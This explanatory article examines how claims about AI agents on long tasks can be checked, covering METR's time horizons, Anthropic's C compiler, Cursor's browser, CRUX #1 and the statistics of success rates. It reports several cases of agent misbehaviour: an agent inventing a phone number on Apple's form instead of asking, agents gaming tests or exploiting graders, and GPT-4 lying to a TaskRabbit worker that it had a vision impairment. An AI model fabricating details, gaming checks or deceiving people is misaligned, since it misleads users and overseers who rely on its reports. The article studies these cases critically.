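# Reproducibility of claims about what AI agents can do on long tasks

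## What is being measured when an AI agent attempts a long task

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) combined with software that lets it work in repeated steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. In 2025 and 2026, companies, universities and non-profit groups began giving agents long tasks, which would take a skilled person many hours, days or weeks, such as building a compiler, running a small shop or publishing a phone app. Many of the reported results come from a single attempt. A result is reproducible if the same testers, or other people, would get it again under the same conditions, so readers need to know those conditions to judge whether it is reproducible.

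### One run from instruction to grade

In a hypothetical test, a team wants to know whether an agent can turn thirty years of a town's rainfall records, stored in several hundred old spreadsheets, into a clean database with a search page. They estimate that a programmer new to the files would need four days. They write an instruction, called the prompt, that describes the files and the result they want.

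The **model** is a language model that a company supplies over the internet. On its own, it takes in text and returns text. The **scaffold**, which many sources call a harness, is the ordinary software around it. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, reads the reply, carries out any command in it, sends back the result, and repeats this thousands of times. It also keeps a file of notes, because the record of such a long job is more text than the model can take in at once. The **tools** are the actions the scaffold offers: running a command, editing a file and opening a web page. The **environment** is everything those actions can read or change, which here means a virtual computer, the spreadsheets, the installed programs and the websites it can reach.

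The testers also set a **budget** of 60 million tokens (the word fragments providers count and charge for), $300, thirty hours and one attempt. Before the real run, they spend a week trying different prompts and settings on practice tasks to get the best performance they can. Testers call this **elicitation**.

In the eleventh hour of the attempt, the agent repeatedly requests a program library from a web address that no longer works, so a tester types in the new address. This is a **human intervention**, an action by a person during the attempt that changes what the agent knows or can do. Eight hours later, the agent outputs a message that the job is complete. The **grader**, a script with fifty test searches whose answers the testers worked out by hand, then queries the database directly. It finds 47 right answers, and the testers had set the pass mark at 45, so the attempt counts as a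 success. The whole attempt is one **run**, and its full record of messages, tool calls and results, including the tester's hint, is the **transcript**.

The score of 47 depends on all of these parts. Another model might have scored lower, but so might the same model with a shorter notes file, a ten-hour limit or no hint. With a pass mark of 48, the same database would have failed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the scaffold and model together. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) also includes the environment, the stopping rule and the grader in what is being tested. The audit it describes began with two reports that used different scaffolds and gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart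 on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software-repair problems. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which number to cite.

That anecdote does not prove that the scaffold caused the gap, since other settings may have differed too. A cleaner comparison comes from METR, a research non-profit that moved its tests to a new software system in January 2026. METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old system, and the other three models showed no significant difference. So the software around a model can change its score, but the size of the effect varies by model.

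### Existence claims and rate claims

The rainfall run supports an **existence claim**, that a system can do something at least once under some conditions, but not a **rate claim**, about how often a system succeeds under stated conditions. Because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, a single success could come from an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten or from one that succeeds in nine out of ten. Testers express rates as pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds; pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds; and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

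Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that the existence claim is often the one worth establishing. They propose **open-world evaluations**, which use a small number of long tasks in real or realistic settings and are judged mainly by reading transcripts closely. They argue that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. In their view, a government that wants early warning needs to know the best that agents can do with enough resources, because what is possible today under favourable conditions may soon be common. In their first experiment, an agent wrote a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention by a person when the agent lost track of where certain credentials were. Anyone can look up the app, so the evidence for this existence claim is very strong.

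Kapoor and colleagues grant that such a success may be weak evidence about a typical attempt. The argument also holds only if the claim includes the conditions of the run. The run supports the claim that "an agent with this scaffold, about $1,000 and one human correction published a simple app." "Agents can publish apps" is a looser claim, and readers will tend to take it as a statement about how often agents succeed.

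Failures are harder to interpret than successes. One failed run does not refute the claim that an agent can complete a task, since the next run might succeed. Even repeated failures are ambiguous. According to Anthropic, when a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken.

### The time horizon

The best-known rate claim about agents is METR's **time horizon**, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the metric.

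METR starts by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task against the clock. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times (multiply n times together, then take the nth root), which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Where it has no usable human times, an expert estimates the length. The agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's later procedure, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve for each agent that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

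p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

The fitting procedure picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable, with less weight on each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so an agent with an h of two hours and a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of thirty minutes.

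A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the original task set was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

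The horizon also depends on the set of tasks used to measure it. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR corrected its task set, enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks, and changed its software. The data are thinnest for long tasks. METR rated 31 tasks in the new set at eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in the fit had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. By May, its public chart carried a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

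The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post whose code an AI mostly wrote, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

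### Re-analysis, rerun and replication

People use "reproduce" for three different checks.

A **re-analysis** checks a result using the original transcripts and outputs, without running the agent again. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's public records of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore an easier advance than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the exponential growth. A re-analysis can expose a bad formula or a scoring error, but it cannot show what the agent would do on another attempt.

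Checking whether an agent's result is reproducible requires a **rerun**, a new run with the same model, scaffold, task and budget. Reruns are routine on short tasks. For example, Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark, a standard set of automatically graded tasks, with 89 command-line tasks. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), each agent attempts every task five times, so each task yields a success rate instead of a single pass or fail.

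A **replication** is a test of the same claim by another team with its own runs. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2025, first circulated in July 2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran three published coding agents five times each on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, along with some deliberately simple alternatives. One alternative just called the model again when its code failed the example tests, up to five times, with a little more randomness each time. The best published agent was not significantly more accurate than this, and one of the published agents cost over fifty times as much. Rerunning only the published agents might have confirmed their scores without revealing that plain retrying did about as well.

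### An older problem

Researchers had met this difficulty before language-model agents existed. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and reward, and the result depends partly on a random seed, the number that determines the computer's sequence of random choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that results varied so much between seeds that comparing two algorithms required many trials. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) described how, if one algorithm is run ten times and the runs are split into two groups of five, the groups' averages can look like the work of two different algorithms. The papers reviewed in the 2017 study had all used five seeds or fewer. *AI Agents That Matter* raised the same concern about language-model agents and added the problem of cost, since an agent can raise its score by retrying. Its HumanEval tests used models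 such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short problems, so its figures describe superseded systems, but its objections to unreported cost and missing standards do not depend on those models.

### Why testers seldom repeat long runs

The straightforward remedy in the reinforcement-learning literature was to run more trials, but this is expensive on long tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reports a median cost of roughly $800 in model fees to test one agent on eight ordinary benchmarks. The single iPhone app cost about $1,000, and an experiment in which agents built a C compiler cost about $20,000, so ten more compilers at that price would cost $200,000. Only about $25 of the app's cost went on development, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A second run with a better way of waiting could have been far cheaper, but it would not have been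 an exact rerun.

Time is a further obstacle. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day in theory, but in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks because the testing software breaks, tasks need repair and people must review suspicious runs. A task that takes an agent days leaves more time for such interruptions, and each restart takes longer.

The environment also changes over time. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that agent results are highly sensitive to tool versions and changing environments, among other factors, and that the open web is especially hard to reproduce. Websites change their forms, and software libraries release new versions. An agent that repeats a task a year later may also find a published solution online and copy it. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues no longer consider results comparable when the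 same open-world evaluation is run a year apart.

The model may also become unavailable. When METR revised its task set, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Kwa and colleagues had earlier had to replace the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the closest available models, relying on OpenAI's statement that they performed equivalently. Even when a model name still works, it may refer to a different model, because providers sometimes point an old name at a new model without notice. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore ask testers to publish the date of each run.

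Finally, the people who publish a long run are usually the people who carried it out. Kapoor and colleagues found little independent verification in their survey of such experiments. A team that has succeeded once has little reason to pay for a second attempt that might fail, and outsiders often lack the details to make one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited eight agent-benchmark papers and found that none specified its software environment precisely enough to guarantee an identical copy, although only one auditor scored the papers and others might judge some cases differently. Testers can still make re-analysis possible by releasing their transcripts, which remain readable after the model and the websites have changed.

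## Stating what was achieved and recording human help

A re-analysis, a rerun or a replication needs a definite claim to check, and news of a long task seldom supplies one. The full headline of Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* ends with the words "With Zero Human Input". InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) covers the same project more cautiously, but "almost" could stand for one keystroke or for two weeks of a person's work. Anyone who wants to check such a headline first has to find out:

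- which system did the work (the model and its version, the scaffold, the number of agents and the budget);
- what task it had, and what the testers ruled out, such as copying code from the internet;
- what result the testers had agreed to call a success;
- how good the product was beyond that mark;
- what people contributed, and when;
- whether the claim is that it happened once or that it usually happens.

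Two software projects of early 2026 drew both admiration and scorn, largely because readers filled in these answers differently.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he set sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can carry out. He asked for a compiler written from scratch in the programming language Rust, compatible with the long-established free compiler GCC, and able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

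The scaffold was a short loop that started an agent with a fixed prompt and started a fresh one whenever a session ended. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, claimed a job by writing a small text file to a shared folder, and merged its changes into the common version when it finished. No agent directed the others, and none had internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents took in 2 billion tokens and produced 140 million, which cost just under $20,000.

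Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs with the new compiler, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Long test output clutters the text a model works from, so he kept the messages to a few lines. Agents would also spend hours running tests if he let them, so he added an option to run only a 1% or 10% sample. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to prevent that.

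The agents got stuck when they reached the kernel. Until then, each had worked on a different failing test, but compiling the kernel was a single task, so every agent hit the same bug and they overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random subset with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in that subset. If it failed, compiling some of those files with GCC instead narrowed the search. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time, and eventually their compiler handled every file.

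The finished compiler was about 100,000 lines long. By Carlini's account, it builds a version of Linux that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, compiles large programs such as PostgreSQL and FFmpeg, passes 99% of the tests in most compiler suites, and can compile and run the game Doom. He describes the faults in similar detail. On x86 machines, the compiler relies on GCC for one early part of the start-up code, because its own version came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so he used GCC's for the demonstration video. Even with all its optimizations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimizations off.

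After Anthropic released the compiler's source code, a user opened the first issue on the project's public tracker, titled "Hello world does not compile". "Hello world" is a tiny program that beginners write first. Kapoor and colleagues cite the issue among the project's documented deficiencies. The title alone does not establish whether the compiler or the user's set-up was at fault. Still, a compiler that builds Linux for Anthropic but fails on a beginner's program for another user is far from "fully functioning".

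Lattner (2026), who has spent much of his career on compilers and helped build the well-known compiler Clang, reviewed the released code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler*. He called the project a milestone and compared the compiler to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He also found design choices that looked like attempts to pass the tests, where a human engineer would have built something more general. He expected the compiler to cope poorly with programs outside its test suite, and thought the issue tracker appeared to confirm this.

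An admirer and a critic could therefore both quote Lattner without disputing any fact about the compiler. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different standards of comparison. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw how far the result fell short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce. The advance was real by the enthusiasts' standard, because in Carlini's earlier trials Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

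The phrase "from scratch" was similarly confusing. The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library, so they did not look anything up during the work. But Lattner considers it clear that the model had trained on the code of GCC and LLVM, the project that includes Clang, and had in effect translated large parts of it into Rust. He did not think this improper, since he had learned from GCC himself. But it makes the result weak evidence that agents can invent a compiler design, as opposed to implementing a familiar one.

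Reports also varied on how much humans contributed. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes "minimal supervision". *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent comparison of the two compilers, states that a person guided the process only by writing test cases. That is roughly true, but "only" is misleading because the tests were most of Carlini's work and one of them enabled sixteen stuck agents to make progress again. The same comparison lists the assembler and linker as finished a few days after Carlini had described them as buggy. He had said that the agents would keep changing the code, so any claim about what the compiler can do needs to specify a version.

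The headline would need much more detail to be checkable. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6, running in a loop with tests that an expert kept improving, once produced a compiler that built a bootable Linux 6.9. GCC supplied part of the x86 start-up code, and the model fees were about $20,000. This is an existence claim, as Carlini intended, because he wanted to find out what models can just barely do.

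### Cursor's browser

In January 2026 Cursor, a company that sells AI coding software, announced a larger experiment. Lin, the engineer in charge, reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and had written over a million lines of code. He linked to the code and showed the browser displaying pages, but did not describe how to run it or what it had to do to count as a success. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without any human intervention. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reported that his post had over six million views. Her headline in *Fortune* included the words "no human help".

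Two days after the announcement, a programmer tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. An entry on the project's issue tracker reported 32 errors and the lack of a stable version. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) checked about a hundred saved versions of the code and found none that compiled cleanly. The critic conceded that Cursor had never explicitly claimed the browser worked, but proposed that the program should at least compile and display a trivial web page.

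The browser met that minimum within days. Cursor added build instructions, and Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports following them on his Mac and getting a working window. Google's home page looked mostly correct apart from a huge plus sign near the search button, and his own blog was legible. Willison had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he said he was very surprised. His test shows that a version from five days after the announcement ran, but not whether the announced version did, or whether people or agents made the repairs in between.

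In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin later described the broken versions as a deliberate trade-off. When he required every change to be error-free, hundreds of agents stalled on the same small faults and got in each other's way, so he let them save faulty code and relied on other agents to fix it soon afterwards. He granted that such a system may need a final clean-up before release. By this account, the project could progress steadily through a hundred broken versions in a row. But a reader needs to know which version the team considers finished to check the result, and the first announcement did not identify one.

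Lin's scaffold is harder to identify than Carlini's. In an early design, agents claimed tasks in one shared file, and twenty agents did about as much work as one to three would have. Lin then moved to a hierarchy in which planners split the work into tasks and each worker carried out one task on its own copy of the code. His first account includes a "judge" agent that decided after each cycle whether to continue. In his second, he describes removing the judge but gives no date, so an outsider cannot tell which scaffold ran that week. The reported number of agents also varies, from "hundreds" in the announcement to about 2,000 at the peak in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026).

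The budget is even less clear. Lin wrote of trillions of tokens, while Kapoor and colleagues list about 3 billion, with an estimated cost of $10,000 to $50,000. Willison describes a status screen from a later session on one machine. It shows what look like token counts, the larger of which is 12.9 billion after 46 hours. If they are, 3 billion seems low for a week on several machines, but no one can work out what the browser cost from the published figures.

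The agents also departed from the task. They switched off the browser's JavaScript, the language that makes most modern pages interactive, because their engine for it was unfinished. They used a library called Taffy for two common kinds of page layout, though Lin thought they should perhaps have written that layout code themselves. He blamed his own instructions, which did not specify how much the agents had to build.

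The phrase "without human intervention" is accurate for a single run but misleading for the project, because Lin rewrote the instructions between runs. He told Willison that once a run had started, people could stop the system but not steer it. An early version of the browser had a structure that could not be extended into a full browser, which he attributed to his initial specification. For a later run, he listed the libraries that agents must not use. He also learned to be more explicit about priorities and speed, after vague wording had sent agents deep into obscure features. Lin wrote that "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans" and that the system made the vast majority of the code changes, so it did not make all of them.

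Much of the disagreement, again, was about whether to judge the project as a test of coordination or as a browser. Lin wanted to study how large numbers of agents work together, and never intended the browser for use. The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes Oliver Medhurst, a developer who accepted that it was a fair demonstration but called it "definitely not a good browser engine" and far more bloated than two existing alternatives. The evidence supports the claim that a very large group of agents, mostly running GPT-5.2, can work for a week without supervision and produce a program that, after some repair, displays real pages legibly, but not the claim that AI can build a browser with no human help.

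### CRUX #1

Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published open-world evaluation lacked something a reader needs, such as a clear target, a record of human help, or public logs. They set out to report a long task with fewer of these gaps in their own series, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). The iPhone app came from the first round, CRUX #1.

The researchers deliberately kept the programming easy because they wanted to test whether an agent could get through the paperwork: signing certificates, a privacy policy at a public address, questionnaires, screenshots, and a review process it did not control. The test would count as a success if the app was published in Apple's store. As a second measure, they counted human interventions and separated the unavoidable ones from those caused by the agent's limitations.

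The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold designed for long-running work with a web browser and other programs. The testers gave it a virtual Mac with administrator rights and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The testers left most of OpenClaw's settings unchanged so that the result would resemble what an ordinary user could expect. They told the agent that it was being evaluated, that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and that it could freely hand certain obstacles to a human, such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. They reasoned that without this last assurance, the agent might have avoided asking for help even when it should.

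The testers then held two dry runs, stopping before submission so as not to burden Apple's reviewers, and fixed several faults in the set-up that these runs exposed. The main run was therefore the first attempt at submission but the third use of the set-up, and a team that skipped the dry runs might have had a worse first result.

In the main run the agent needed about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit. Apple approved the app ten days later. During that time people stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the interventions to Apple's rules or to infrastructure:

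- OpenClaw's background program crashed once, and a person restarted it by hand.
- A person approved the public release, a step that Apple reserves for people.
- Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as the second step of a secure login, so a person had to deal with these. By subtraction, this accounts for the remaining two of the four.

The fifth, over the mislaid credentials, was the agent's own fault. When it asked for help, a team member suggested reusing the login details it already had and completing the login check. The agent searched its notes, found a stored access key in a hidden folder and resumed monitoring without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a memory management failure because the agent recovered once someone prompted it.

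The agent should probably have asked for help a sixth time. Apple's form had a field for a contact phone number, and the agent entered a plausible one from the range reserved for fiction, though it had asked the testers for credentials in the same run. Apple approved the app, and the testers found the made-up number only later, in the logs. They suspect that their instructions encouraged this, since avoidable requests counted against the agent. If so, counting interventions against an agent can make the count misleading, because the agent may make something up instead of asking, and the run then looks more autonomous than one in which it asked.

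The testers' choices also explain part of the cost. Development cost $25, while checking Apple's review queue cost about $975, partly because the testers had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of thirty. Partway through, without any instruction to save money, the agent handed the checks to subagents and shortened its daily notes, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that changes to the scaffold could cut the total by a factor of ten.

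Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and the picture the agent made for the store page contains obvious formatting errors, so approval is limited evidence of quality. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objection, so the run doesn't show how the agent would respond to a rejection. The run supports only the claim that this agent, after two rehearsals and with five human actions, once got a simple and slightly defective app into the store.

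### What people supplied, and when

Kapoor and colleagues survey ten projects and briefly label the human role in each, using "monitoring" for the compiler and "setup-only" for the browser. Neither label fits well, because Carlini did more than monitor and Lin rewrote his set-up between runs. Asking when people helped and what they supplied is more informative.

| Help | When it comes | What it supplies | Example |
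|---|---|---|---|
| Task choice | Before any run | A goal that suits the agent's strengths | Lin chose a browser partly because its specification is detailed and anyone can see how well it works |
| Prompt writing, including tests | Before a run or between runs | Instructions and a way to check progress | Lin listed the libraries that agents must not use |
| Repair of infrastructure | During a run | A return to working order | A tester restarted OpenClaw |
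| Permission | During a run | An approval that the agent may not give | A tester approved the app's release |
| Hints | During a run | Knowledge or ideas about the task itself | A tester suggested that the agent reuse its login details |
| Selection of outputs | After a run | A choice of which result the public sees | A team discards a failed version and publishes the next |

The same action can be part of the task or a hint, depending on when it happens. A test that Carlini wrote on the first day was part of the task. The GCC comparison, which he wrote after the agents had got stuck on the kernel, counts as a hint because it supplied an idea about how to find the fault, even though he never typed a message to an agent. It was a major intervention if the two weeks count as one run, but if each of the 2,000 sessions counts as a separate run, it came between runs and nobody intervened. A report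 of "no human intervention" therefore needs to state what counts as a run.

The choice of task can help an agent a great deal, even when it doesn't look like help. Another project in the survey, by an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, used Claude to recreate most of Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, for about $1,100. Programmers who examined the result pointed out that the project had relied heavily on existing test suites. The agent wrote the code, but somebody had chosen a target for which other people had already written tests specifying what every part should do. Claiming a similar success on a product without such tests would be a stronger claim.

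A crashed scaffold is the hardest case to classify. Kapoor and colleagues filed the OpenClaw crash under infrastructure and called this a judgment call. The argument for their choice is that the crash happened in ordinary software outside the model, and a restart gave the agent no information about Apple's forms. The argument against it is that an agent is a model together with its scaffold, so when the scaffold crashes, the agent has failed. The testers had also kept OpenClaw's standard settings to learn what a typical user could expect, and a typical user would have met the crash too. Either classification can be right, depending on the claim. The crash is incidental to the claim that "Claude Opus 4.6 can get an app published", but it is enough to refute the claim that "Claude in OpenClaw can get an app published unattended".

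The cause of a crash also matters. In the compiler project, one agent ran a command that shut down every program of a certain type on its machine, including the loop that kept the agent running. From outside, this would look much like the OpenClaw crash, because the process had stopped and a person was needed to restart it. But here the agent's own command caused the crash, so a restart would have rescued the agent from its own mistake.

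Restarting an agent can also help it with the task. Lin found that his agents still needed periodic fresh starts to stop them drifting or fixating on one approach. A person who restarts a confused agent with a clean memory may be giving it the help it needs, even if the record describes only a repair. To classify a restart, a reader therefore needs to know what stopped, what caused it, and what the agent had in its memory before and after. Outsiders can look for these details in the public logs of CRUX #1.

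Many retellings of an older test of GPT-4 left out the human help. In 2023 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. In many retellings, the model went online and hired a person by itself. According to the testers, GPT-4 had no good tool for using web pages, so a researcher acted as the browser, carrying out its commands and describing the pages to it. When prompted to think out loud, the model reasoned that it should hide what it was.

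GPT-4 wrote the lie itself, so the story is still good evidence that the model could produce a deception that served its task. It is poor evidence that the model could act independently online, because a person filled in for a missing part of the scaffold and could decide what to mention about each page. OpenAI also reported that the versions tested were ineffective at the larger task of copying themselves and acquiring resources without help.

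### The case for allowing help

Kapoor and colleagues argue against forbidding human help altogether, as a tester might prefer to do given these complications. They think ordinary benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. A task precise enough for automatic grading is also precise enough for a company to train its models on, so scores can exceed real ability. Scores can also be too low, because an agent able to do the job may fail on a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or an awkward button. Clearing each obstacle by hand is impractical with hundreds of tasks but feasible with one.

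If a test is meant to find the most an agent can do, ending the run at a CAPTCHA gives the wrong answer, because people with a strong motive would clear the obstacle themselves. A spammer who wanted to flood the App Store would need the eight hours of preparation only once for all later apps, and a few taps of approval would hardly deter them. The testers took this prospect seriously enough to warn Apple four weeks before they published.

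Kapoor and colleagues describe the aim as finding an "upper bound", a term that needs some care because one success establishes only a lower bound on the best possible performance. Another scaffold or a larger budget might do better. If humans helped, the success is a lower bound on what the agent and its helpers can do together. That is still useful for early warning, provided that the claim mentions the human help.

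The main objection to human interventions is that accounts of the result tend to omit them, even though they sometimes made the difference. The survey includes an experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and others, who asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when left alone, producing solutions that exploited the test without doing the job. Claude Code, one of the two, succeeded when a person guided it. The guided result could be called an upper bound on Claude Code's ability, or equally an achievement by Papailiopoulos with a capable tool. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the line between the two is hard to draw and that headlines can overstate autonomy unless testers document the help they gave.

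Testers may help with obstacles that are "incidental" to the ability under test, but they also decide which obstacles count as incidental. CRUX #1 tested whether an agent could get through Apple's procedures, and a login dialog is part of those procedures, so a sceptic could say that people did some of the agent's work. However, before the run began, the testers had excluded the steps that Apple requires a person to perform. An exclusion made in advance is much more convincing than one made after the agent has failed, when everybody wants the run to continue.

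What the helper had to know also matters. Anybody can restart a program or approve a login, so any user could use an agent that needs only such help. To give the hint about the login details, the helper only had to remember having supplied them. The GCC comparison required somebody who knew how to isolate a fault in a compiler, so the compiler result applies to agents that have an expert's help.

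Kapoor and colleagues describe other limits that careful records of help do not remove. Open-world evaluations cannot rank models, because they have so few runs that the variation between attempts can exceed the difference between two agents. Judging the product often takes an expert a lot of time, as it did when Lattner read the compiler. The transcripts of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, more than anyone can read closely, even with software to help. The testers of CRUX #1 monitored the agent daily but discovered the invented phone number only afterwards. They have released the full logs and acknowledge that these may contain other behaviour they missed.

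## What one successful run shows and how many runs are needed

In CRUX #1, the agent's one submission led to a published app, so the agent succeeded in its only run. Its **success rate** on the task is the share of attempts that would succeed if the testers could repeat the run many times under the same conditions. A single success rules out very few values of that rate.

### One run

One successful run rules out only very low success rates. A success would be a fluke if the agent's true rate were 1%, but unsurprising if it were 60% or 90%. The usual exact 95% interval excludes a rate if results at least as good as the observed one would occur less than 2.5% of the time at that rate, or if results at least as bad would. The interval is therefore 2.5% to 100% after one success in one run, and 0% to 97.5% after one failure.

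That is enough for an existence claim, which needs only a rate above zero, but it is almost no evidence for a rate claim.

Readers often have evidence that the interval leaves out. If an agent has passed most similar tasks, it probably did not get lucky on this one. Bayesian statistics includes this evidence by starting with a judgment of how likely each success rate was before the run. But if all rates seemed equally likely beforehand, one success gives a 95% interval of about 16% to 99%. To narrow it much further, a reader has to use results from other tasks and argue that those tasks are similar enough.

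### Ten runs

Ten runs leave more uncertainty about a model's success rate than most people expect. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests models on a simulated company network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. A newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

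An increase from 3 successes in 10 runs to 6 in 10 does not establish that the success rate doubled. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 of 10 and about 26% to 88% for 6 of 10, and the two intervals overlap for most of their length.

Fisher's exact test calculates how often a gap at least this large would arise by chance. If the version made no difference, the nine successes could have fallen anywhere among the twenty runs, in 167,960 equally likely ways. In 62,120 of these, or about 37% (p = 0.37), one version has at least six of the successes. That is far above the 5% that researchers conventionally allow. The newer version would have needed 9 successes in 10 runs, against the older version's 3 in 10, to meet that standard.

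The test does not show that the versions are equally good. Even if their true success rates were 30% and 60%, two sets of ten runs would produce a p-value below 5% only about one time in eight. Testers would need roughly 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early version of the model from a "much stronger" one released in April. This may well be right, but these twenty runs are too few to establish it. Equal counts do not establish equal ability either. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, but its true success rate could still be very different from that of either version of Mythos Preview.

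### How many successes support a high rate

Suppose a company claims that its agent succeeds more than 80% of the time. An agent with a rate of exactly 80% would succeed in n runs out of n with probability 0.8^n. For thirteen runs this is 5.5%, and for fourteen it is 4.4%. It therefore takes fourteen straight successes to support the claim at the 5% level. The same calculation gives the number of runs for other rates, and for a record with one failure in it:

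| Claim | Runs needed if all succeed | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

At the prices in the earlier examples, fourteen runs of the iPhone app project would cost about $14,000, and fourteen runs of the C compiler project about $280,000. Very high success rates are impractical to measure even on short tasks. METR does not publish a time horizon at 99% success because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

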